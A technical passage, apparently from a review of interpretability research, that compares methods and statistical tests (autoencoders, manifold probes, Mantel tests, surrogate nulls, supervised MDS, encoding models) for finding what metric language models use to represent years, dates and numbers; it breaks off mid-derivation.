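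The autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B behaved like the redundant ones, spreading each shape over many overlapping elements. Bhalla and colleagues trained them on 500 million tokens at layer 19, with 64, 128 or 256 elements active at a time, and analysed only the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance.

The spreading affects distances between years because some elements responded to the last digit and others to the decade. A group with only the decade elements would place 1951 and 1958 almost at the same point, then jump at 1960. Adding the last-digit elements would place 1950 and 1960 closer together, since both years activate the element for zero. Either way, similarity would depend on more than the gap between the years, even if the model's own curve were smooth.

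Two autoencoders trained on the same layer can also divide a curve differently. Repeating the GPT-2 tests with several autoencoders would show how much the values of 0.84 and 0.99 depend on one particular group of elements. Engels and colleagues added up the active elements of the group, so an element that stays off contributes nothing. Another check is to project the original vector onto the space that the group spans, which keeps everything the model stores in that space. For days and colours in Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found that projection reproduced the continuous shape more faithfully than adding up the active elements did.

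Their results come from a different model, and they did not examine Bloom's autoencoders for GPT-2. The near-perfect order of the years also shows that the selected group kept at least part of the curve. The spacing of the years is less certain, and the choice between plain and logarithmic years depends on it.

### The Manifold Probe

Modell's Manifold Probe, which found the functions that roughly separate decades and states in Llama 2-7b, uses neither an autoencoder nor a neighbour graph. It requires many inputs with known values of the concept, and it assumes that each representation is a sum

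x = φ(z) + η(ξ)

where z is the concept value, such as a year, ξ stands for everything else in the text, and the two are statistically independent. The probe estimates the curve φ in two stages.

1. **Find the readable functions.** To match a smooth function f with a linear readout w·x + b, the probe minimises

   Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

   where the sum runs over the inputs. The last two terms penalise large weights and sharply bending functions. The function f must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would fit perfectly. Each later function must also be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

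2. **Find their directions.** For each function fₖ, a linear regression of the representations on fₖ gives the direction uₖ along which they change with it. The estimated curve is φ̂(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z).

A standard eigenvalue calculation solves the first stage exactly, so the result does not depend on where a search starts.

Modell took his titles and places from two collections that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had assembled. Each input was a short string such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", and he took the representation from its last token. He fitted the probe on half of the inputs and tested it on the other half.

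For places, three functions were much easier to read than all the others, and the best of the three was easier to read than latitude or longitude. Functions of time and functions of place both became easier to read through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

Modell tried to shift the model's answers by adding the curve's vector for a chosen year to the representations of 1,400 titles, 200 from each decade. In the layers where this worked, the model became more likely to output a release year within two years of the chosen one. It still output a year about as often as before, except when the chosen year was in the 1950s. There is no comparable test of the partial sums from GPT-2's autoencoder.

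Modell did not compare the curve with any candidate metric, but this could be done. Since φ̂ is a smooth function of z, one can compute path length by adding up its speed ‖φ̂′(z)‖ from one year to the next, with no risk of false edges. The speed is constant if plain years are the right metric, and increases in proportion to 1/(R − z) if the right metric is logarithmic with reference year R. The direct test would be harder because the method determines the curve only up to a shift, which changes the angles between its vectors but not its path lengths.

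The independence assumption is also a problem for release dates. The average representation of titles from year z is φ(z) plus the average of everything else represented in those titles. If disco songs cluster in the 1970s, the average for those years includes part of the representation of disco, and the probe will include it in the time curve. An autoencoder may represent disco with separate elements, which the researcher can leave out.

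The probe also needs a lot of data. Modell estimates that the largest models might require tens of thousands of examples. With fewer, he suggests first reducing the dimension by PCA, which again requires choosing how many components to keep.

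## Telling a real relation from chance

Modell and colleagues report a ξ of 0.84 and an r of 0.99 for the concept of years, but no p-values. They call their two checks "diagnostic tests" and use them to judge whether a metric is plausible. How often chance would produce such values depends on how chance is defined. Vectors unrelated to the calendar would almost never produce values this high, but a smooth curve that violates the second hypothesis can still have a fairly high ξ.

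### Dependence among pairs

Chatterjee shows that if observations are independent, the two variables are unrelated and the second is continuous, √n·ξ approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/5 as the number of observations, n, grows. By this formula, ξ would have a standard deviation of √(0.4/4,950), or about 0.009, for the 4,950 pairs formed by 100 years, and about 0.0025 for the 66,430 pairs formed by 365 dates. For the dates, a ξ of only 0.02 would be about eight standard deviations above zero.

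The formula does not apply here because the pairs overlap. Each year belongs to 99 pairs, so one unusual vector changes 99 similarities. The similarities also constrain one another. If the vectors for 1950 and 1951 have a cosine of 0.995, they are 0.1 apart, and their similarities to any third year can differ by at most 0.1.

A simple case shows how large the error can be. Suppose the similarity of years i and j is aᵢ + aⱼ, where the aᵢ are independent random numbers with variance σ². For n years, the average similarity over all pairs has variance 4σ²/n. The textbook formula divides the variance of a single pair, 2σ², by the number of pairs, which gives 4σ²/(n(n − 1)). For 100 years, the textbook standard deviation is too small by a factor of √99, or about 10. The effect on ξ depends on the data, so researchers estimate it by shuffling.

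### Shuffling the items

The shuffle has to move whole items, here the years, and not individual pairs:

1. Compute ξ for the real data.
2. Assign the 100 years to the 100 vectors at random.
3. Recompute the distance between the years in every pair, sort the pairs again and recompute ξ. The similarities stay as they were.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 9,999 times.
5. Count the shuffles in which ξ was at least as high as in the real data, add 1, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value.

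Shuffling leaves the vectors unchanged, so it preserves the dependence among their similarities. If the sample contains several vectors for one year, each shuffle must keep them together. The indirect test works the same way, with r in place of ξ. The neighbour graph depends only on the vectors, so the researcher needs to build it only once.

This is the *Mantel test*, which Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. Mantel multiplied the two distances for each pair and summed the products over all pairs, but the procedure works with any coefficient.

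Any choice that depends on the labels has to be repeated in each shuffle. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, searches over many periods to find circles and helices, so it records the highest score over all periods in each shuffle. Modell and colleagues tried two metrics for the distance between years, so a matching test would record the higher of the two ξ values in each shuffle. If the number of principal components is chosen to improve the fit, that choice also has to be repeated.

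With few items, the p-value cannot be very small. The seven days of the week can be ordered in 5,040 ways, but rotating or reversing the order leaves all circular distances unchanged. Each set of distances therefore occurs 14 times, so p cannot fall below 14/5,040, or about 0.0028.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists use the same shuffle in *representational similarity analysis* (RSA). They record brain activity for a set of stimuli, tabulate how dissimilar each pair of activity patterns is, and correlate this table with one that a theory predicts. The direct test is a version of RSA with ξ as the coefficient. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) prefer a test across subjects when there are at least 12, but recommend shuffling the stimulus labels when there are fewer. A single language model is like a study with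 one subject. The toolbox requires at least 20 stimuli for the shuffle because nobody had validated the procedure for very small sets.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, applied RSA inside language models. Their prompts gave the days of the week a new order, such as one starting with Wednesday and Monday, and told the model that the normal order no longer applied. They took the representation at the last token of the prompt, averaged it over many questions about each day, and compared the resulting table with circular distances. In Gemma-31B, an open model from Google, Spearman's correlation was 0.87 with the imposed order and −0.03 with the normal one, averaged over ten random orders. Of all 5,040 possible orders, the imposed one fitted best.

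Because the researchers chose the order at random, an accidental property of the day names cannot explain the match. Shuffling afterwards cannot rule out such a property, because how common each name is, for example, might happen to follow the calendar. A rank correlation provides little evidence about the shape of g.

A p-value also gives no margin of error. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt et al., 2023) estimates one by resampling the stimuli with replacement and dropping the pairs that match a stimulus with itself. This works less well for ξ because resampling creates several copies of some pairs. The copies have identical similarities, so wherever two of them land next to each other in the sorted list, the jump between them is zero, which artificially raises ξ. Repeating the test on random subsets of the years, without duplicates, avoids this.

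### Criticisms of the Mantel test

Most criticism of the Mantel test comes from ecology, where researchers often compare two quantities that are both *autocorrelated*, meaning that their values tend to be similar at nearby places. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2012) simulated pairs of unrelated quantities at 50 sites and tested each pair at the 5% level. The test gave false positives in 6% of cases without autocorrelation, 19% with moderate autocorrelation, and about 30% with strong autocorrelation. With 200 sites, the false-positive rate reached 55% in some versions. The *partial* Mantel test, which is meant to remove the effect of geographical distance, also produced far too many false positives.

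The shuffle causes these errors because it destroys the gradual variation of one quantity. The real data contain two smooth quantities, which produce large correlations more often than the smooth and scrambled quantities in the shuffled data. Guillot and Rousset conclude that the test in effect rejects the absence of spatial structure, not the independence of the two quantities.

The direct test is less prone to false positives because one of its two distances is the gap between the years themselves. Guillot and Rousset accept the Mantel test for comparing a fixed coordinate with one random quantity, provided that the quantity's statistical behaviour is the same everywhere along the coordinate. If so, a small p-value is good evidence that the vectors are related to the years. The false positives would return if a researcher compared the vectors with another property that drifts over the century,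 such as how often texts mention each year. Both would change gradually, so the test could easily produce a small p-value even if frequency had no effect on the vectors.

Ecologists disagree about when to use the Mantel test. Pierre Legendre and Marie-Josée Fortin would reserve it for hypotheses that can only be stated in terms of distances. The Molecular Ecologist's *Should we use Mantel tests in molecular ecology?* (2015) similarly accepts it for true dissimilarity data but not for spatial relationships. Guillot and Rousset reply that a hypothesis about distances is always a hypothesis about the process that produced the individual items. Their point applies even to the second hypothesis, which is explicitly about distances, because the results expected by chance depend on how the vectors could have arisen.

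One remedy, shifting all labels by the same number of steps to keep neighbours together, does not work for dates. If every date moves by 30 days, all the circular distances stay the same, and so does ξ.

### What smoothness alone produces

We learn little about representations of years or dates by rejecting independence. Nili and colleagues call explaining some of the variation in a brain representation "a very low bar" for a theory, since many theories will do so. The order of years along the curve is enough to reject independence. Modell and colleagues found a Kendall's correlation of 0.97 between that order and the calendar, while the correlation for 100 shuffled years has a standard deviation of 0.068.

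Any curve that changes gradually makes neighbouring years similar, whichever metric is correct. The accelerating arc violates the second hypothesis for |z − z′|, but its ξ is still about 0.625 in a large sample without noise, and the label shuffle would easily reject independence for both the plain and the logarithmic distance between years. Nili and colleagues warn against using label shuffling to compare two theories, because it simulates the case where neither theory is related to the data, while the relevant null hypothesis is that both are equally related.

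Smoothness also produces shapes that look meaningful. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on arithmetic and nuclear physics, discusses "phantom oscillations", wave-like principal components that appear in smooth data even if nothing in the data oscillates. Each component has its own frequency, and the slower ones explain more variance, so plotting the first few against one another can give a winding curve.

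Gurnee and colleagues show that a simple construction can produce ringing. They placed unit vectors around a circle in 150 dimensions, with each vector similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to those further away. When they kept only the five leading dimensions, similarity began to rise and fall with distance. It still depended only on distance, because all positions on the circle are equivalent in this construction. The second hypothesis requires this uniformity as well as similarity between neighbours, and an arbitrary smooth curve lacks it. A sharper null should therefore keep the gradual change without imposing the uniformity.

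### Random smooth curves

One such null consists of random curves that are as smooth as the real one. The researcher draws each coordinate as a random function of the year, with covariance

exp(−(x − y)²/(2ℓ²))

between years x and y, and scales the resulting vectors to length one. The length ℓ controls how quickly the curve changes, and can be set so that neighbouring years are as similar as in the model. The p-value is the share of random curves whose ξ is at least as high as the observed one. Guillot and Rousset used the covariance exp(−|x − y|/κ) for their landscapes. It would be a poor choice here, because similarity would fall linearly at short range and the curves would be infinitely long.

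The number of dimensions strongly affects the result. If the covariance between two years is c, the cosine of their vectors in D dimensions scatters around c with a standard deviation of roughly (1 − c²)/√D. For c = 0.5, this is about 0.43 in three dimensions and 0.014 in 3,000. Random curves in thousands of dimensions therefore satisfy the second hypothesis almost perfectly, because the covariance depends only on the gap between the years. In a few dimensions, the similarity of years the same gap apart varies much more along the curve. For a fair comparison, the random curves should have about as many dimensions as the real feature representation occupies. The researcher can also let ℓ vary over the century to allow for models that stretch some periods more than others.

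### Surrogates with matched autocorrelation

*Surrogates* are artificial data that keep chosen properties of the real data and randomise the rest. A common method, *phase randomisation*, treats each principal component of the dates as a series of 365 numbers and splits it into waves. It keeps the height of each wave, shifts each one by a random amount, and adds them together. Each component keeps its autocorrelation, so the average inner product between dates any given number of days apart stays the same until the vectors are rescaled to length one.

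A circle shows what this null can detect. Its coordinates, cos z and sin z, are the same wave a quarter of a turn apart. Random shifts α and β turn them into cos(z + α) and cos(z + β), which usually trace an ellipse. The inner product of the points at z and z + d is then

cos d + cos(α − β) cos(2z + d + α + β)

The inner product averaged over all positions z is cos d, as on the circle. But its value at a given position also depends on z, unless α and β differ by a quarter or three quarters of a turn. A loop that satisfies the second hypothesis should therefore have a higher ξ than most of its surrogates, even though their average decline in similarity is the same.

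Phase randomisation suits years less well, because it treats 1999 and 1900 as neighbours, and the jump between them adds fast waves that the real curve lacks. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), which compares such methods for brain recordings, objects that phase randomisation treats the observed spectrum as fixed, although it would vary in a new experiment. Short series are also a problem. *A statistically robust framework for detecting and classifying hysteresis patterns* (2026), an astrophysics paper, sets a minimum of six observations. A series of seven weekdays only just exceeds this minimum and has only three frequencies to randomise.

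No published study appears to have tested a candidate metric inside a language model against random smooth curves or phase-randomised surrogates. The closest work addresses other questions. David and Fomin used a null that preserves the tendency of a model's vectors to point in a shared direction, but not their smoothness. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shuffles labels or dimensions, which also breaks up any smooth curve.

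*Priors in Time* (2025) studies how representations change from token to token within a text. One of its surrogates replaces each similarity with the average for all pairs of tokens the same number of positions apart. Applied to years, this would produce a table in which similarity depends only on the gap between years. Such a table would be a benchmark for a perfect fit, so it could not serve as a null. Modell and colleagues have published their code, so the sharper tests should be fairly easy to run on the same three concepts.

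## Comparing rival distances for the same concept

Each test so far evaluates one candidate metric. Researchers often have several, such as plain and logarithmic years, and need a common score to choose between them. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. For each candidate, supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) fits a linear projection of the representations so that straight-line distances match the candidate as closely as possible. It then measures the error on inputs left out of the fit, and the candidate with the smallest error is chosen.

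### Fitting a projection to a proposed metric

Let xᵢ be the representation of input i, yᵢ its label (such as a date, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) and d the candidate metric. SMDS looks for a matrix W that minimises

L = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs. W reduces each representation from thousands of numbers to three. Minimising L exactly is expensive, so Tiblias and colleagues use an approximation with two steps:

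1. **Build the ideal shape.** Classical multidimensional scaling turns a table of distances into coordinates. Here the table contains the distances d(yᵢ, yⱼ), which depend only on the labels, so each input gets a target position on the proposed shape.
2. **Fit the projection.** A linear regression with a small penalty on large weights finds the W that best maps the representations to their targets.

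SMDS is therefore a linear probe whose target is a position on a shape instead of a single number. Its error on the left-out inputs is the *stress*

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²

which is 0 for a perfect match. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better. The square root of S is the typical error as a share of the typical distance. A score of 2 means an error of about 37%, a score of 3 about 22%, and a score of 6 about 5%.

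They compared seven candidates. In the table, δ is the absolute difference between two labels.

| Shape | Distance |
|---|---|
| Line | δ |
| Logarithmic line | difference between the logarithms of the labels |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) |
| Logarithmic semicircle | the same, with the difference of logarithms in place of δ |
| Circle | 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ)) |
| Discrete circle | min(δ, M + 1 − δ), where M is the largest label |
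| Clusters | 0 for equal labels, 1 for different ones |

### Which shapes won

Each prompt described three people and ended with a question about them. For example, one prompt included the sentence "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", gave dates for two other people, and ended "The first person that took a bus was". The label was the correct person's date. Other prompts used durations from one day to four years, frequencies from daily to every six years, times of day, and twentieth-century events, such as the day Pius X became Pope. Three variants kept the dates or times but asked about the season, warm or cold months, or the part of the day.

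Tiblias and colleagues took representations from every layer of eight models. Five were trained to follow instructions: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 3B, and Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The other three were the base versions of the smallest models. A separate test on three models used cities labeled by latitude and longitude.

The researchers split the data into ten parts, fitted W on nine and computed the stress on the tenth, and repeated this five times. They used a Friedman test to check whether the candidates' average ranks differed more than chance would explain, and a Nemenyi test to compare the ranks pair by pair. For most tasks, the winner was not clearly better than the next two or three candidates. They therefore drew 500 bootstrap samples, fitting W on inputs drawn with replacement and scoring it on those not drawn. With this method, the winner was clearly better than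 all its rivals for every task except warm and cold months. They left the 70B model out of this step because it would have needed too much compute.

The table gives the cross-validated scores for the instruction-tuned models, and the scores of three of them after the researchers shuffled the labels.

| Task | Best shape | Score | Score with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | circle | 2.5–3.3 | 0.8–1.0 |
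| Durations | logarithmic line | 2.8–3.4 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Frequencies | logarithmic line | 3.7–3.9 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Twentieth-century events | semicircle | 2.0–2.6 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Times of day | circle (semicircle in Gemma) | 1.1–1.5 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Seasons | clusters | 6.0–8.5 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Parts of the day | clusters | 6.2–8.8 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Warm or cold months | no clear winner | 6.0–7.5 | 0.2–0.4 |

For cities, a sphere beat a flat map in all three models, scoring 2.1 to 2.3 against 1.8 to 1.9. It also beat a cylinder and distances along the Earth's surface. We can learn little about the models from the comparison with surface distances, because straight-line and surface distances give the same path lengths on a sphere, as on a circle. The projection also measures straight-line distances, which puts surface distances at a disadvantage.

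The shuffled scores are well above zero because a cloud of points can have roughly the right distances by chance. A random two-dimensional cloud of the best size scores about 1.0 against the circle. Times of day score barely higher than this at the end of the prompt, although a clear circle appears earlier, at the time expression.

Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether a model uses the directions that SMDS finds. They added random noise along these directions in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, at the last token of the date or time. Accuracy fell as the noise grew, even when they added it along only two directions. Noise along random directions had no detectable effect unless it covered about 100 or more. The model therefore needs the information in the SMDS directions. But the noise would obscure dates whether the model arranged them in a circle or along a line, so this experiment does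 not favour either arrangement.

### What a good score leaves open

SMDS can find a geometry that contributes little to the model's own distances. Suppose a representation varies with a value z between 0 and 1 as (0.1z, z³), leaving aside the scaling to length one. In this space, the distance from 0.5 to 1 is 6.5 times the distance from 0 to 0.5. Yet a projection that keeps only the first coordinate and multiplies it by ten gives evenly spaced values with zero stress. A projection onto the second coordinate fits the metric |x³ − y³| equally well, so both candidates get a perfect score although they imply different spacings.

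A good score therefore shows that linear functions can read the proposed coordinates from the representation. This is a weaker claim than the second hypothesis, that the model's own cosine similarities follow the metric. If curves bend to make many functions readable, as Modell and colleagues suggest, several metrics should score well on the same curve. Tiblias and colleagues raise the similar possibility that models keep several valid geometries and use the one that suits the task.

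The problem is greatest for concepts with few values. If four groups of points do not lie in one plane, a linear map can move them to any four positions in three dimensions. On the season question, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.4 for clusters, 6.1 for a line and 6.0 for a circle in the bootstrap test, corresponding to errors of 4%, 4.7% and 5%. The model clearly separates the seasons, but these scores are poor evidence that all four are equally far apart. When there were only two groups, warm and cold months, six of the seven candidates had identical scores. Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler probes for such features.

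SMDS also received different labels for the two questions, dates for the one about who came first and seasons for the one about seasons. Some of the change from circle to clusters may therefore come from the labels rather than the model. Fitting season labels to the representations from the first question would show how much.

The shuffled controls also do not rule out memorization of individual values. Several prompts can share a date or a duration, so the held-out inputs include values that also occur in the fitting data. With thousands of dimensions available, a projection might place each familiar expression separately, without any smooth shape connecting them. Giving each value a new label and keeping that label in all its prompts would control for this. Tiblias and colleagues evidently shuffled labels prompt by prompt, because consistently renaming the four seasons would not have changed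 the cluster score. Holding out whole ranges of values, such as all dates in March, would be a more demanding test of the circle.

Rival shapes often get similar scores. For twentieth-century events in Llama 3.1 8B, the semicircle scored 2.07 and the logarithmic semicircle 2.01. The bootstrap makes such a difference statistically significant, but with enough bootstrap samples, almost any consistent difference becomes significant. All 500 samples come from the same few hundred representations, so they show that the ranking is stable for those prompts but provide little evidence about other wordings or events.

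The comparison can only select a shape from its list, and some listed shapes are at a disadvantage. The discrete circle measures distance in steps around a loop, but no four points can have straight-line distances that match those step counts. For four equally common values, even its ideal shape scores only about 2.9. The discrete circle scored between 2.8 and 3.1 on the season question in every model, so its poor result follows from the formula.

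The logarithmic results have a much wider margin. For frequencies in Llama 3.1 8B, the stress was 0.025 for the logarithmic line and 0.118 for the plain one. However, Tiblias and colleagues point out that their labels were logarithmically spaced, so the compression may be an artefact. If a model only sorted durations into four ordered, equally spaced groups (days, weeks, months and years), its representations would already resemble a logarithmic line. Testing evenly spaced durations written in a single unit, such as 100, 200 and 300 days, would separate the two explanations.

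### Weighting several distances at once

SMDS fixes the metric and adjusts the representation. *Metric-learning encoding models* do the reverse: they keep the model's own distances and adjust the metric to fit them. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*. For two inputs, let D be the list of their distances on each feature, such as 0 if two sentences have the same tense and 1 if they don't. The method predicts the distance between the representations as

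√(DᵀWD)

and learns the matrix W. If W has no interaction terms, the squared prediction is simply w₁d₁² + w₂d₂² + …, with one weight per feature. This form suits the picture of a representation as a sum of parts in nearly perpendicular subspaces, since by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distances within perpendicular subspaces add up.

For (0.1z, z³), the encoding model would give nearly all the weight to the metric |x³ − y³|, because z³ dominates the actual distances. SMDS would rate both metrics as perfect. The two methods are therefore suited to different questions, and the encoding model is closer to addressing the one Modell and colleagues ask.

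Jalouzot and colleagues require W to be a positive matrix, and say that this preserves the properties of a metric even when features interact. It does if the interaction weights are not negative, but otherwise the triangle inequality can fail. For example, it fails when grammatical person and tense each have a weight of 1 and their interaction has a weight of −0.9. Sentence A is in the first person and past tense, B in the second person and present tense, and C in the third person and past tense. A and B differ in both features, so the distance between them is √(1 + 1 − 1.8) ≈ 0.45, as is the distance between B and C. A and C differ only in person, so the distance between them is 1, which is more than the sum of the other two distances, 0.89.

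In BERT, an older language model from Google, the difference between questions and statements separated short sentences most strongly, followed by the type of subject and then tense. The order was the same in 25 further copies trained from different random starting points. In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues extended the method to 43 models and twelve linguistic features. They chose W to maximise Spearman's correlation between predicted and actual distances, so only the order of the distances counted. On sentences not used to choose W, the correlation was about 0.2 in the earliest and latest layers and 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle ones, so the twelve features left much of the geometry unexplained even in the middle layers.

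These experiments concern grammar, but the method works with any distance. A researcher could enter plain years, logarithmic years and the number of differing digits together, and measure how much less accurate the prediction becomes when each one is shuffled. Plain and logarithmic years would be hard to separate because they are so strongly correlated that shuffling only one reduces accuracy very little. The BERT study used a conditional form of shuffling designed for this problem, but it works best when the correlations are mild.

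### Integers as quantities and as strings

Numbers show why a mixture of distances may be necessary. A language model reads "200" as text, so it could treat 200 as close to 199, because the quantities are close, or as close to 100, because only one digit differs. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of all pairs of integers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two distances:

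- The *Levenshtein distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string of digits into the other. It is 1 for 100 and 200, and 3 for 199 and 200.
- The logarithmic distance is, apart from a tiny correction for zero, 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. It is 0.5 for 100 and 200, and 0.005 for 199 and 200.

Averaged over the models, the logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, the Levenshtein distance alone explained 21%, and both together explained 73%. The separate figures add up to more than 73% because the two distances explain some of the same variance. Replacing the logarithmic distance with the plain difference lowered the combined figure to 57%.

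The mixture depends on context. When each number in the prompt appeared inside "str()", which marks text in many programming languages, the share explained by the Levenshtein distance rose to 31% and the logarithmic share fell to 41%. With "int()", which marks integers, the shares were 16% and 65%. Unfamiliar notation also raised the Levenshtein share. When GPT-4o compared numbers written in base 4, the Levenshtein distance explained 43% of the variance and the logarithmic distance 30%, compared with 36% and 43% in ordinary notation.

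The models wrote these ratings, but Marjieh and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 25, they trained one linear probe to read the logarithmic distance from the last token of the prompt, and another to read the Levenshtein distance. The first probe's output had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithmic distance. The second probe's output had a correlation of 0.65 with the Levenshtein distance, but also 0.53 with the logarithmic one. Both distances are therefore partly readable, but the Levenshtein distance is less cleanly separated. The prompt asks the model for a comparison, and the probes read that comparison, so they do not measure how far apart the vectors for two numbers are.

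If the vectors follow such a mixture, neither distance alone will pass the direct test, because pairs at the same numerical distance will differ in similarity depending on their digits. The same could happen with years, since the dictionary elements that Bhalla and colleagues found for last digits and decades in Llama 3.1 8B would produce such a mixture.

### Three accounts of how years are spaced

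Li and colleagues tested this mixture of explanations on years. They asked twelve models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, and compared three distances: the Levenshtein distance, the difference between the logarithms of the years, and the difference between the logarithms of how far each year is from 2025. For years on opposite sides of 2025, the last distance adds the logarithms instead of subtracting them. This formula fails near 2025, since it gives 2024 and 2026 a distance of zero and is undefined for 2025 itself.

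The distance based on 2025 fitted best in six of the twelve models, with an R² of up to 0.63, although in one of the six it explained less than 4% of the variance. The Levenshtein distance and the logarithm of the year each fitted best in two models. In the two smallest Llama models, none of the three distances explained anything. When the prompt said "number" instead of "year", the logarithm of the number fitted best in nine models. The same digits produced different similarities depending on whether the prompt called them years or numbers, which supports the idea of a reference point in time.

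Li and colleagues also estimated the reference point without assuming a formula, by finding where neighbouring years looked least alike. This gave 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B and about 2010 to 2012 for three other models. They warn that other properties of the years affect these estimates.

In the embedding models, the Levenshtein distance, which compares digits, predicted similarity about as well as the distance in time based on 2025. For cosine similarities from OpenAI's large embedding model, R² was 0.57 for the distance based on 2025 and 0.54 for the Levenshtein distance. For Google's Gemini embedding model, the values were 0.52 and 0.54, respectively.

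| Study | Data | Rivals compared | Best fit | Implied spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modell and colleagues | vectors for 1900–1999 in GPT-2 small | plain years; logarithm of years before 2019 | logarithm of years before 2019 | wider near the present |
| Tiblias and colleagues | projected vectors for twentieth-century events in eight models | seven shapes | semicircle in all five instruction-tuned models | even |
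| Li and colleagues | ratings of years from 1525 to 2524 by twelve models | digits; logarithm of the year; logarithm of distance from 2025 | logarithm of distance from 2025 in six models | wider near 2025 |

If years are evenly spaced along a semicircle, the path length between two years is proportional to the number of years between them. Modell and colleagues rejected that distance for GPT-2. Even spacing is also favoured by the theory of Karkada and colleagues, which starts from word counts that depend only on the gap between two years.

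The findings may still be compatible. Tiblias and colleagues never tested a metric that stretches recent years, so their results do not show that the semicircle fits better than the metric Modell and colleagues propose. If their labels for events increase with the year, as those for dates do through the calendar, their logarithmic shapes stretch the early part of the century. A fitted projection could also make an unevenly spaced curve appear evenly spaced. This requires something close to the plain year to be readable from the model, and in Llama 2-7b, Modell's Manifold Probe found that the most readable function of time was close to the plain year.

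The inputs also differ, because the prompts about events never state a year. Digits therefore cannot explain their geometry, but the model has to recall when each event happened, and recall errors would blur the spacing. Two of the three base models answered only about 1% of these questions correctly, and those two showed no semicircle.

Li and colleagues' ratings cover a thousand years, so much of the fit may come from the distant past and future, where models treat most years as alike. They do not include the plain difference in years among the rival distances, but the difference in the logarithm of the year is a close substitute. The gap between the logarithms of consecutive years shrinks by only 40% between 1525 and 2524, and by 5% within the twentieth century.

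Testing all the candidates on the same vectors, without a fitted projection, would settle more than another comparison across studies. A few pairs of years would be enough to separate them. The pairs 1900–1910 and 1989–1999 each span ten years and differ in one digit. Plain years and digits therefore both predict equal similarity for the two pairs, while the metric based on 2019 puts the later pair much further apart. Comparing 1958–1959 with 1959–1960 would test the digit distance. Plain and logarithmic years predict almost the same similarity for these pairs, but the digit distance is larger for the second, which differs in two digits instead of one.

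## Why language statistics would produce such a relation

The tests described so far look for a distance that fits a trained model's vectors. Karkada and colleagues start from the training text instead. They argue that words for nearby dates or places appear together more often than words for distant ones, and that training turns this pattern into the geometry of the model's vectors. Under their assumptions, similarity depends on distance for every pair of values, not only for nearby ones. However, the formula they fit to word counts is not smooth enough for the path-length theorem.

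### From word counts to vectors

The proofs concern *word embeddings*, in which each word has one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Methods such as word2vec learn these vectors only from how often words occur near one another. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding words i and j together in a short stretch of text (up to 16 words apart in these experiments). For unrelated words, Pᵢⱼ equals PᵢPⱼ. The *normalised co-occurrence matrix* M* measures the departure from this:

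M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

An entry of M* is 0 for unrelated words and positive for words that appear together more often than chance predicts. If they appear together twice as often, the entry is 0.667, which is close to log 2, or 0.693. In general, M* approximates the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ), a standard measure of word association.

Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that word2vec approximately minimises ‖WWᵀ − M*‖², where the rows of W are the word vectors. The entries of WWᵀ are the inner products wᵢ·wⱼ, so training pushes each inner product towards the matching entry of M*. If the vectors have enough dimensions and M* has no negative eigenvalues, WWᵀ equals M* at the minimum.

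The central assumption is *translation symmetry*. Each word in a family, such as the months, has a position xᵢ, and

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ × C̃(dist(xᵢ, xⱼ))

for some function C̃. January and February should then attract each other as strongly as November and December. When we substitute this into the definition of M*, the factor PᵢPⱼ cancels and leaves 2(C̃ − 1)/(C̃ + 1), which depends only on distance. Calling this function C gives

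wᵢ·wⱼ = C(dist(xᵢ, xⱼ))

Setting i = j shows that every word vector in the family has the same squared length, C(0). The cosine similarity of two words at distance d is therefore C(d)/C(0). This ratio is the function g(d²) in the second hypothesis, and here the relation holds at every distance.

In real text, about half the eigenvalues of M* are negative, so the word vectors reproduce a version of the matrix with those signs flipped. Karkada and colleagues checked that the entries for months and years in this version are also a function of distance, though a different one.

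### Waves around a loop

For a loop, translation symmetry determines the shape almost completely. Place L words evenly at positions between −1 and 1, and treat −1 and 1 as the same point, so that the loop has length 2. Take a wave cos(kx) with k = πn, which completes n cycles on the way round, and multiply it by the matrix of values C(dist(xᵢ, xⱼ)):

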